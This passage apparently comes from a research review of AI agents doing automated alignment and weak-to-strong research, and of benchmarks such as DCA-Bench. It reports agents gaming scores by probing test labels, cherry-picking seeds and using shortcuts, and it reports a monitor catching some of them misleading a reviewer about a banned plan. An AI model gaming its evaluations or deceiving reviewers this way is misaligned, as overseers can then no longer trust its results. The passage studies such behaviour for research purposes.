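The people submitted first proposals that they couldn't test or revise. Each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The geometric mean also penalizes untested ideas heavily because it drops sharply when any score is near zero, and on three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero and passed the capability check. On deception, six human proposals closed an average of 20% of the gap, compared with 85% for the agents' best methods averaged over several runs.

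Chen and colleagues give the same caveat about iteration and regard the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine. In their experiments, thirty runs that each began with a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, although people still chose the failures and the tests.

In another trial, the agent could only write training data. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had optimised its data for that audit, so the scores probably overstate how close the two models are in general. The researchers did not test whether any of the gains last through extensive reinforcement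 learning on other tasks.

### How often agents gamed the score

An agent can raise a score without improving the student model in the intended way. Wen, Qiu and colleagues saw this in an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). A weak model labelled examples, often wrongly, and agents looked for ways to train a stronger student on those labels. The score was 0 if the student was no better than the weak model and 1 if it was as good as a student trained on correct labels.

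Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 on a task about choosing the better chat response. Two researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. One agent-designed method, which scored 0.78, is relevant to repairing labels more generally. It estimates the chance that each label is wrong from features such as the teacher's confidence and the stronger model's prediction. Confident learning, by contrast, assumes that this chance depends only on the item's true class.

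The agents also found several ways around the task:

- On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they didn't need the teacher's labels.
- On programming, they ran the code against tests to find out whether it was correct.
- They trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.
- They changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct labels.

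Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks and don't report how often they occurred. Capping submissions prevented the tricks only when the cap was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task.

Harder or newer test questions did not always expose the shortcuts. On mathematics and programming, methods that relied on patterns in the dataset also did well on these questions, presumably because the same patterns held there. The team therefore recommends testing on entirely new datasets. The best method from the chat task scored 0.94 when applied to mathematics and 0.47 when applied to programming. The second method they tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. The label-estimating method gave no significant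 gain when the team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

In the August study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some cases fell into more than one group. One resubmission ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to fix, but none of the 39 became a reported result.

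The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor used the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning. The figure can't show whether cheating became rarer after April, because the earlier study gave no rate and had different rules. In August, agents submitted trained models instead of answers, so they could no longer uncover labels by changing one answer at a time.

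### Faults without a test

The strongest of these results are for faults that somebody could already measure. A3 needs an example of the bad behaviour, and the August agents needed benchmarks for it. Chen and colleagues state that their agents have nothing to optimise without benchmarks. They suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, but someone would still have to notice the failure first.

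*AutoDataBench* comes closer to testing discovery, because the agents had to find out for themselves what was wrong with the function calls. Before GPT-5.6 Sol had received any score, its first datasets reached 79.2 to 80.3, compared with 70.45 for a random sample. It evidently found many of the important problems by inspecting the data, although a better mix of examples may also have raised the scores.

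Even so, those errors lowered the score that the agent was trying to raise. A student model that opens 9% of its reasons with "Remember that" can still give the right verdict every time. A loop guided by accuracy would leave that phrasing in place, since removing it wouldn't raise accuracy.

*DCA-Bench* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is an older study but the most direct test of discovery. It collected 221 real problems from eight platforms where people share datasets. In one, the documentation listed 194 stories but the file contained 190. Agents received the files and had to find the problem. The best agent found about 30% of the problems without a hint and 78% with the most specific hint, which described the problem in general terms, named the files and gave part of the context.

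So the agents could recognise many of these problems once they knew what to look for, but usually didn't find them unaided. The files averaged more than 3 million tokens per case, so much of the difficulty was deciding where to look. The models included DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3, and current agents would probably do better. But users or maintainers had already reported the problems in the benchmark, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can find a fault no person has noticed.
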